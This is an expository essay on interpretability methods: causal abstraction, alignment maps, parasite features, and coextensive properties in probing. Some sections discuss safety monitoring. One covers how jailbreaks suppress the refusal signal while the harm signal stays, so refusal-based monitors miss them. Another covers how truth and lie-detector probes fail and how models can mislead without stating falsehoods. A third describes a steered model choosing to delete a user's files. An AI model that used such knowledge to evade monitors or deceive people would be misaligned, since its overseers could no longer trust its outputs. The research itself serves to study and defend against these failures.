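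The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target also isn't always a natural state. In their four-entry example, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for it, so the network doesn't put it in class A. An average is a reasonable target when the activations for a class form a single cluster, but here the network recognises class A in two separate ways and the average falls between them. For now, Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions take the network from its natural activations, and repeat the interventions in varied contexts to see whether the effect holds.

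## Matching parts of a network to a model of the task

Tests like Che and Li's measure how much of a difference in behaviour moves with a feature's value, but they don't show what the feature contributes to the calculation. To find out, researchers can use causal abstraction. They write a small model of one way to solve the task, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether interchange interventions on the model and on the network give the same outputs.

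### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might add x and y first and then add z. As a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, this becomes

S = x + y

w = z

output = S + w

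The hypothesis is that the activations at some location L₁ in the network play the role of S and those at another location L₂ play the role of w. This pairing of variables with locations is called an alignment. Researchers rarely know the right alignment in advance, so they usually search through many.

To test an alignment, researchers pick a base input and a source input, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The causal model's output for the base is 6. For the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If they set S to 9 while the model processes the base, w stays at 3 and the output becomes 12. They then make the matching change in the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), recording the activation at L₁, and inserting that activation at L₁ while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the network now outputs 12, it agrees with the causal model on this pair.

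One pair shows very little. If L₁ held y + z and the network added x afterwards, the same swap would also give 12 (1 + 11). Using a different source, such as (4, 7, 0), would distinguish the two possibilities.

| What L₁ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 8 |
| x + z | 12 | 6 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

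Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to agree for every base and every source, which makes a million ordered pairs from the 1,000 possible inputs. If they always agree, and the same holds for L₂ and w, then every intervention on the causal model's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

Real networks seldom agree perfectly with the model of the task, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. Only swaps between different inputs therefore provide evidence beyond ordinary accuracy.

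### What a match adds to use

The network would be using L₁ whether L₁ held x + y, y + z or x alone. A match shows which of these L₁ holds, and also what L₁ does not contribute. Suppose researchers copy the activation at L₁ from a run on (1, 2, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3). S is 3 for both inputs, so the output should stay at 6. The two activations may well differ, and a probe might recover z from them. But if the output stays the same in all such swaps, the network isn't getting z from L₁.

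Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, deciding how two sentences are logically related. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their causal model compares matching phrases, such as the two subjects, and combines the results step by step up a tree. A classifier based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test set right, and parts of it matched parts of the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure. So the method can return a negative result, which matters because some versions of it hardly ever do.

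### The choice of alignment map

The addition example gives each variable its own location, but trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose the network stores S and w in two neurons:

h₁ = 0.6S + 0.8w

h₂ = 0.8S − 0.6w

and computes its output as 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals S + w. The base (1, 2, 3) gives h = (4.2, 0.6) and the source (4, 5, 6) gives h = (10.2, 3.6). Swapping only h₁ produces an output of 14.4, and swapping only h₂ produces 6.6. Neither is 12. But S equals 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. If researchers first convert the activation into the coordinates S and w, swap S there, and convert back, they get h = (7.8, 5.4) and an output of exactly 12.

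An alignment map is an invertible function that does this conversion. Distributed alignment search, the method that Grant and colleagues modified, learns a linear map, usually a rotation. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

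- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, and show that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers (the usual architecture of language models) if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be so narrow that some words can never be the model's top choice.

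The result holds because, if each input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can return whichever activation makes the network give the same output as the algorithm. The map therefore performs the computation that, according to the hypothesis, the network performs.

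The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. In one task, the input is two pairs of items, and the right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. They left small networks at their random initial settings and trained only the alignment map. With their most flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

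They got a more extreme result with Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried. Those models can't do the task at all, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model has learned the algorithm.

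The map was scored on new sentences, but the names in them had appeared in its training data. Accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training. This fits the idea that linear maps reveal something real, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't support that intuition with an argument. A linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

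Linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly, but with unrestricted maps, researchers will find any algorithm they look for.

### Linear maps can create false matches too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough. They imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connections to later layers, so it can't affect anything. The neuron's value, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The model's value along the direction that controls the verb, n, gives "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is, say, −0.5 for each.

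An alignment map can use g + n and g − n as its coordinates, where g is gender and n is number. These are −1.5 and −0.5 for "the man", and 0.5 and 1.5 for "the woman". If we copy only g + n from "the woman" into "the man", the coordinates become 0.5 and −0.5. These convert back to g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model writes "the man are". The verb changes because the copied coordinate combines gender and number, though the swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

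Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs by some property, another direction reliably controls the output, and the gaps between groups are wide enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also produce one. Checking how far the intervention moves the network from its natural activations may not catch the problem, since the model could reach the new value of n on other sentences.

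They also found a match that a researcher could easily have believed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the model uses this algorithm, then replacing the variable's value during 27 + 64 = 91 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer to 81. They found no good match for the carry variable using rotations alone, but they did find one using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates.

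But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. A backup mechanism could explain the small drop, but two other observations make a parasite feature more likely. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Researchers could also link the carry to adding or subtracting numbers other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

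### A reply based on generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if a suitable alignment map makes the two match, and they are willing to count any invertible map as suitable. Even a very strange map lets an experimenter control the network as if it were running the algorithm, which they consider enough for a minimal notion of implementation. But they deny that every such implementation explains how the network succeeds.

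Their example is the task with two pairs of items. A step-by-step circuit works out whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two results are the same. A shortcut circuit works out whether the left pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items at once. It never computes whether the right pair matches, but its two values determine this. If the left pair matches and the answer is "yes", for example, the right pair must match too. An invertible map can therefore turn the shortcut circuit into the step-by-step one. To set "the left pair matches" to false in the shortcut circuit, an experimenter has to change both values, and the change to the answer depends on the right pair.

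Many people would say that the shortcut circuit doesn't really run the step-by-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this intuition to what we usually want from an explanation, which is to predict behaviour in untested cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces and is then shown arrows. If the child compares each pair separately and can tell up from down, the step-by-step model predicts success with arrows. If the child fails, the inner state that compared faces represented sameness only within a limited domain.

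On this view, no single class of maps is legitimate for every purpose, and the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Linear maps are a sensible default to the extent that they pick out states the network itself uses, because the network can then apply the same algorithm to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. An alteration might be as small as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

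This is a good answer to the results on untrained language models, since the learned maps failed when the names changed. It works less well against parasite features. Every correct method of addition gives the same answers as the carry algorithm, so the model's success on new sums doesn't show that it uses the carry variable that researchers found. They still need tests like the ablation to show that.

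### Inputs that cannot separate two algorithms

Even with a very simple map, a match depends on which inputs researchers test. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. A system has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an inner unit, X₃, and copies X₃ to the output. X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

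The causal model is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines the output. Suppose someone correctly aligns Y₂ with X₃ but wrongly aligns Y₁ with X₂. Setting X₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the system's output to 1, and setting Y₂ to 1 does the same in the causal model. The system and the causal model also agree on all the other permitted tests, so the causal model passes even though it attributes the output to an input that does nothing. On the input (1, 0), the system would output 1 but the causal model would predict 0.

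One commenter suggested that such an explanation is acceptable if it explicitly states its condition, here that X₁ equals X₂. The post's author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the account of the mechanism. That seems right, because the causal model still implies that changing X₂ alone would change the output. Another commenter showed that every match depends on the inputs tested, since for any match on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a system that behaves identically on all of them and differently on a new one.

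Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a trained network in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between parts of the input. One location in layer 7 matched the final answer on about 78% of swaps, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the location mostly holds the answer.

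Li and colleagues looked for the inputs on which the match held. They linked two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted outputs, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. One group contained mostly inputs for which "A and B" is false. The answer for those inputs is C, so a location that tracks only C looks as if it holds the answer. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a location that held only C would match the final answer on about 81% of random swaps, so a score of 78% is no evidence that the location holds more than C. When Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the whole formula. They recommend reporting the inputs on which a match holds as well as an overall score.

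### Pearl's hierarchy

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

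| Rung | Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable there | That layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The activations affect refusal on the tested prompts | They are the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
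| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model wrongly complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Interchange interventions belong on the middle rung when researchers average their effects over many prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that rerunning a network on the same prompt with one activation changed reaches the counterfactual rung only if researchers also have a model that specifies what stays fixed during the change. They list the question of when swapping activations in a transformer meets this condition as an open problem. Causal abstraction can help because researchers must state such a model to use it. For the same reason, Joshi and colleagues name it as the ideal further evidence for anyone who has shown that steering works and wants to claim that the network has an internal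 variable for the concept.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence that the language is unclear than that the findings are false.

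### What the variables refer to

In these examples, every claim placed on Pearl's hierarchy is about how causes inside the network affect its output. Establishing a claim at a higher level doesn't show what a variable refers to in the world.

In the addition network, researchers call the variable S "x + y", but the test doesn't depend on the name. A causal model with the variable T = 100 − (x + y) and the output 100 − T + z would pass the same swap tests. The three input digits could also be counts of apples in three baskets or goals in three matches, and L₁ would match S just as well.

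Geiger, Harding and Icard deal with this by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content, setting aside how they got it. Given that assumption, a variable between them can get its content from its role. If two inputs represent faces, a variable that compares them can represent that the faces have the same expression. If the inputs represented arrows, the same variable in the same circuit would represent that the arrows point the same way.

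Suppose researchers write a causal model for the question about January in Sydney and Oslo, with a variable that is 1 for southern cities and 0 for northern ones, and that reverses the seasons when it is 1. Suppose also that the hemisphere feature matches this variable in every swap, for every city and month they try. This would be much better evidence than a successful probe or a steering effect, because it would show that the feature reverses the seasons in the language model's answers. But the match would not rule out the rival description, "city whose name often occurs near *January* and *beach*". As long as both descriptions fit the same cities, renaming the variable changes neither its values nor the words the causal model predicts.

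## When two properties go together in the data

Two properties are coextensive on a set of inputs if every input in the set has both or neither. The rival descriptions of the hemisphere feature, "southern city" and "city whose name often occurs near *January* and *beach*", may be coextensive on the cities that researchers test. The same difficulty arises for any coextensive pair.

Suppose two properties, F and G, go together in the data, and researchers have labelled a feature as representing F. The argument that their experiments can't favour F over G has four premises.

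1. F and G coincide on every input tested.
2. A probe's score depends only on the activations and the labels. F and G give every input the same label, so a probe for F has the same score as a probe for G.
3. Interventions have the same predicted results under either hypothesis. For an interchange, researchers choose two inputs that differ in F and predict that the output will change accordingly. Those inputs also differ in G, and someone who thought the feature represented G would predict the same change. Ablating the feature should also spoil the same answers either way.
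4. A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis.

So evidence of use on those inputs can't show which property the feature represents. In terms of probability, with F and G standing for the two hypotheses about the feature,

P(F | result) / P(G | result) = [P(F) / P(G)] × [P(result | F) / P(result | G)]

If both hypotheses predict the result equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many more inputs of the same kind are tested. Background knowledge can still favour F, for example if the network has no plausible way to compute G, but that support doesn't come from the test.

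The third premise can fail when the network also performs a task for which only F matters, because an intervention can then distinguish F from G by its effect on that task.

Harding's definition of use doesn't avoid the problem. It requires an intervention that disturbs the probes for F but not those for G, and if F and G apply to exactly the same inputs in the data, the two sets of probes are the same.

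### A scanner mark that predicts pneumonia

Suppose researchers study a network that classifies chest X-rays. Their test set has 1,000 images, 500 of which show pneumonia. One hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. That hospital treats most of the severe cases, so the mark appears on 490 of the pneumonia X-rays and only 10 of the healthy ones.

The network has a feature that detects only the mark, which the researchers haven't noticed. They see that the feature is active on 490 of the 500 pneumonia X-rays and inactive on 490 of the 500 healthy ones, so it detects pneumonia with 98% accuracy. When they ablate it, the classifier gives the same answer for every image and its accuracy drops to 50%. They conclude that the feature represents pneumonia.

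They are wrong only about the feature's label. On this test set, the feature carries about 0.86 bits of information about pneumonia, out of a possible 1, and the classifier depends on it.

To find this out, they need a set of X-rays in which the mark and the disease are independent, with 250 X-rays for each of the four combinations. The table gives the scores for four things the feature might detect.

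| What the feature detects | Accuracy for pneumonia, original set | Accuracy for pneumonia, balanced set | Accuracy for the mark, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark | 98% | 50% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Pneumonia and the mark together | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| Either pneumonia or the mark | 99% | 75% | 75% |

The last two rows have identical scores, so the researchers should also look at each combination separately. A feature that requires both properties is inactive on a pneumonia X-ray without the mark, while a feature that responds to either one is active.

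The original set already contained 20 X-rays that could have exposed the mistake. A real pneumonia detector that made random errors 2% of the time would probably get at least 19 of them right. The mark detector gets all 20 wrong, but its average accuracy over the 1,000 images doesn't show where the errors fall.

The balanced set shows what the feature responds to, but not what the classifier depends on. The network might have another feature that detects inflamed lung tissue, and probes would then find both properties. So the researchers should also intervene on the new inputs. They could take the mark feature's value from a healthy X-ray with the mark and insert it while the network processes a healthy X-ray without the mark. If the diagnosis changes to pneumonia, the diagnosis depends on a feature that tracks the mark.

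### Harmfulness and refusal

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions on building a bomb. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that ablating one direction stops models from refusing many harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so in ordinary data the harmful requests are nearly the same as the ones the model is going to refuse. Many researchers nevertheless assumed that this direction represents harmfulness rather than the model's decision to refuse.

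Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected the exceptions: harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last word of the request and at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. They chose these positions because the models refused much less often without the markers.

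When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the whole prompt were closer to those for harmless requests it had also accepted. When it refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for refused harmful requests at the second. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* points out another explanation, that the later activations also reflect harmfulness but the model has misjudged these requests.

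To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Steering along either made the models refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering experiment couldn't distinguish them. They then added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. In their example, the model answers "No" for a request about baking a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".

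The steering results are good evidence that the directions have different effects. The harmfulness direction makes models refuse ordinary requests, so it doesn't simply make them agree. The results are weaker evidence about whether models normally use these directions, because steering may take the activations outside their normal range. The evidence about the refusal direction is also ambiguous, because, as a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out, answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction might mainly produce words typical of refusals, and that they hadn't established whether models have a more general concept of declining.

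The distinction matters for monitoring because a monitor that read the refusal signal would tend to miss some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. These jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues report that on harmful requests disguised by persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests.

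Later work supports the separation in another model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer.

Harmful requests also tend to be morally wrong, so a model's refusals could depend on moral content in general rather than on harm specifically. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 matched pairs of requests, swapping larger and larger parts of the activations that carry moral information. Larger swaps had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap included a single direction for harm. This suggests that refusal depends on harm rather than on general moral content, although about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the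 moral part of the activations. In a Llama model, refusal did seem to depend on broad moral content.

Harmful requests also tend to contain alarming words. For *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), researchers took 96 prompts and added either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden", using 24 pairs of words. For each of eight models, they used the differences between the two versions to compute a direction shared across prompts and words. On new insertions, the shift along this direction predicted how much the added word raised refusals, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.77. Adding "bomb" to the end of a prompt need not make the request more dangerous, so some of what looks like a response to harm may be a response to vocabulary.

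### Probes for truth

A probe that could tell whether a language model represents a statement as true might work as a lie detector. Researchers usually train such probes on simple statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes this way on LLaMA 30b, using statements collected by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts and 72% to 77% on companies when they hadn't been trained on the subject being tested.

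Almost none of these statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added one, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% for scientific facts and between 43% and 56% for companies. They then trained new probes on all the original statements plus the negated statements from the other subject, but accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. The probes had found a property that correlated with truth in the original data rather than truth itself.

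Adding more negations to the training data would probably help. But the probe might still detect "true and commonly believed", or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some of these alternatives will remain however the data is refined. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, which tend to be ones that experts accept and anyone can look up. To separate truth from expert acceptance, they would need true statements that experts reject, and would have to know which ones those are.

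A method called contrast-consistent search doesn't need labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, the loss for the pair is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The loss is low when the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Truth meets this condition, but so do other properties, such as being believed by most people, on any question where most people have a view. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

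Newer studies find that the confusion with negation depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. On new statements of the same kind, AUROC was almost 1 from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so those probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled both kinds well.

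The researchers also measured two directions: one along which true and false statements swap sides when the statements contain a negation, and a general one along which they don't. At layer 7, the first direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. So the negative results from 2023 don't show that language models lack a general truth direction. A probe's accuracy on affirmative statements can't show whether researchers have found it.

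Besides negation, a truth probe may be detecting an instruction to play a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the characters, most of the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.86 in Llama 3.3 70B. But in this comparison, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and no true answer did. When true and false answers followed the same instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

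Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were tracking whether an answer complied with instructions. To test this, they used questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and paired a true answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". Seven of the eight probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rank the false answer higher. The eighth scored 0.96, but it completely reversed the correct ranking on a different test.

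They then trained a probe of their own on data that included instructions to give wrong answers. It scored a perfect 1 on the compliance test and on two tests of other rival properties. They say this is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate these properties. Its score of 0.976 on the role-playing answers is more impressive.

Truth probes can still be useful, but these problems limit what a good score shows. A probe may also be tracking what the model believes, which matches the truth on easy facts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that truth probe readings predict whether a model will retract its own answers, which is more consistent with the probes tracking belief than truth. Berger's *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) found that models can mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect probe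 for lying would miss some deception.

Causal evidence doesn't settle which of the two properties a feature represents. In a comparison across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one method found a causally relevant direction that failed the tests of correlation and generalisation.

### A coffee feature that is active on coffins

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are especially easy to mislabel. There are so many that researchers usually generate the labels with another language model, which is given passages on which a feature is active and produces a description. Researchers commonly check the description by measuring how well it predicts the feature's activation on other passages. If two properties nearly always occur together in ordinary text, a description that names the wrong one can pass this check.

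Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature at layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". They also steered against the feature on a prompt unrelated to coffee, an unfinished sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model continued with "coffin", and with strong steering it wrote about a "casket" instead. The intervention suppressed the word but left the idea intact, as we would expect if the feature tracks a string of letters. A prompt about breakfast wouldn't have shown this, because steering against the feature could suppress the word "coffee" whether the feature tracks the letters or the idea.

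Another feature, at layer 18, fits its label much better. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and the string "coff" doesn't occur in Japanese script. Steering along the feature made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

Ronge and colleagues found several other mismatches. A feature labelled as being about Morocco activated on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

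Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels. For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that suited its label better than the other four labels. The intended feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets of terms. These results show that a feature can respond to the right topic and have the expected effect on the output even when its label is wrong. Because the cases were hand-picked from one model, they don't show how common mislabelling is.

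### The limits of separating inputs

The remedy in each of these cases was to find inputs on which the candidate properties differ and, where possible, to intervene on those inputs. For the hemisphere feature, researchers could use Ushuaia, which is southern and cold, and Honolulu, which is northern and warm. But these cities separate hemisphere only from warmth, and researchers must think of warmth as a candidate before they can test for it.

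*The Pain Axis* (2026) shows how separating one pair of properties can lead to separating another. The researchers steered a language model along a direction labelled "pain" and let it choose between a button and a switch that did nothing. Some buttons promised relief but also did harm, so the model could have been responding to either. To separate the two, the researchers described a button only as deleting the user's poems and photos. The model chose it 75% of the time when steered along the pain direction, 13% when steered along a random direction, and never without steering. The promise of relief therefore wasn't needed for the model to choose a harmful button. However, the steered model named the harmful button whichever question the researchers asked, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

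Von Klinski and colleagues also found signs of a rival property that nobody had identified. In Gemma 4, one published probe was nearly perfect on the tests for compliance and the two other rivals, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-playing instruction. Some other property must have caused the low score, and the researchers expect more rivals to be found.

The number of cases researchers need also doubles with each added property. To distinguish two properties from each other and from all their logical combinations, such as "true and commonly believed", they need examples with both properties, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. For ten properties they would need 1,024 kinds of example. Some cases can't exist. On a flat page, every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, so no drawing can separate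 the two properties.

### Features that stand for a cluster

Sometimes there may be no fact about which property a feature represents. A feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards and influential experiences was also active on "exposure" in photography. Ronge and colleagues ask whether the label was wrong or whether the feature combines several human concepts. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, so "harmful" may cover several things that the models treat somewhat differently.

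Williams and colleagues question the related assumption that a network has one true division into parts. With a larger dictionary, a feature often splits into several narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines which dictionary is correct. They suggest judging a division by how well it serves a given purpose, such as prediction or control. If they are right, it may be a mistake to expect each feature to match exactly one human concept.

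This may well be right about some features, but the two properties occurring together in the data isn't enough to show it. The feature in the X-ray example responded to the mark and not to the disease even before anyone built the balanced set, so there was already a fact for the researchers to discover. If the feature represented a cluster, we would expect a mixed pattern on the balanced set, perhaps with strong activation when both properties are present and weaker activation when only one is. Even if there is no fact about whether a feature represents pneumonia or the mark, calling it a pneumonia feature is still unjustified.

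A clear pattern on the balanced set doesn't by itself settle what the feature represents either. Someone could argue that the feature represents pneumonia and activates wrongly on healthy X-rays with a mark. Answering this objection requires a standard for when a feature's activation is wrong.

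## What would make a feature's activation an error

When the X-ray feature activates on a healthy X-ray that has the scanner's mark, the activation is an error if the feature represents pneumonia, but not if it represents the mark. The researchers' experiments don't settle which of the two it represents.

### Horse, or cow at night

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with an early theory that a mental state represents whatever it correlates with. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, gives a standard counterexample in which someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. We want to say that the person's "horse" state has misrepresented the cow. But the state correlates with horses and also with cows at night, so the theory implies that it means "horse, or cow at night" and that the person has made no mistake. Landau and Keren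 trace the argument to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem.

Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't help. Suppose a feature R in an image network is active on 100 pictures, of which 90 show horses and 10 show cows at night. Then P(horse | R) is 0.9, but P(horse or cow at night | R) is 1. In general, for any conditions A and B,

P(A or B | R) ≥ P(A | R)

as the philosopher Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). If a state represented whatever its activation made most probable, every error would become part of its content and no state could ever be wrong.

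New inputs don't solve this problem, though they can often separate coextensive properties. The researchers already have an input that isn't a horse but activates the feature, and they don't know whether to treat that activation as evidence about the feature's content or as a mistake.

Interpretability researchers call a feature polysemantic if it is active on several unrelated kinds of input. The dialogue argues that some of this apparent ambiguity may be error. In its example, a network that removes noise from pictures restores a noisy picture of a cow at night as a horse. The network's "horse" feature may represent only horses, and its activation on dark cows may be an error. But a researcher who collected the inputs on which the feature is active would find some dark cows among them and might conclude that it has two meanings.

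The opposite mistake would be to say that the "coffee" feature represents coffee and was in error when it was active on "coffin". The steering result counts against this, because the later layers seem to use the feature as a sign of certain letters. How the network uses an activation is evidence that the correlation alone leaves out.

### Correcting a feature and checking the output

Harding's test for misrepresentation uses this kind of evidence. Suppose researchers think that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They change the activation to indicate a noun, without altering the other information it carries, and check whether BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

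Let q be the true probabilities of the labels, h the activation, and a the intervention. The intervention has to satisfy

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. When the true label is certain, D_KL is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to that label. If the probability of "noun" rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the divergence falls from 2.32 bits to 0.51 bits. The intervention must also meet the control condition from Harding's test of use, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before.

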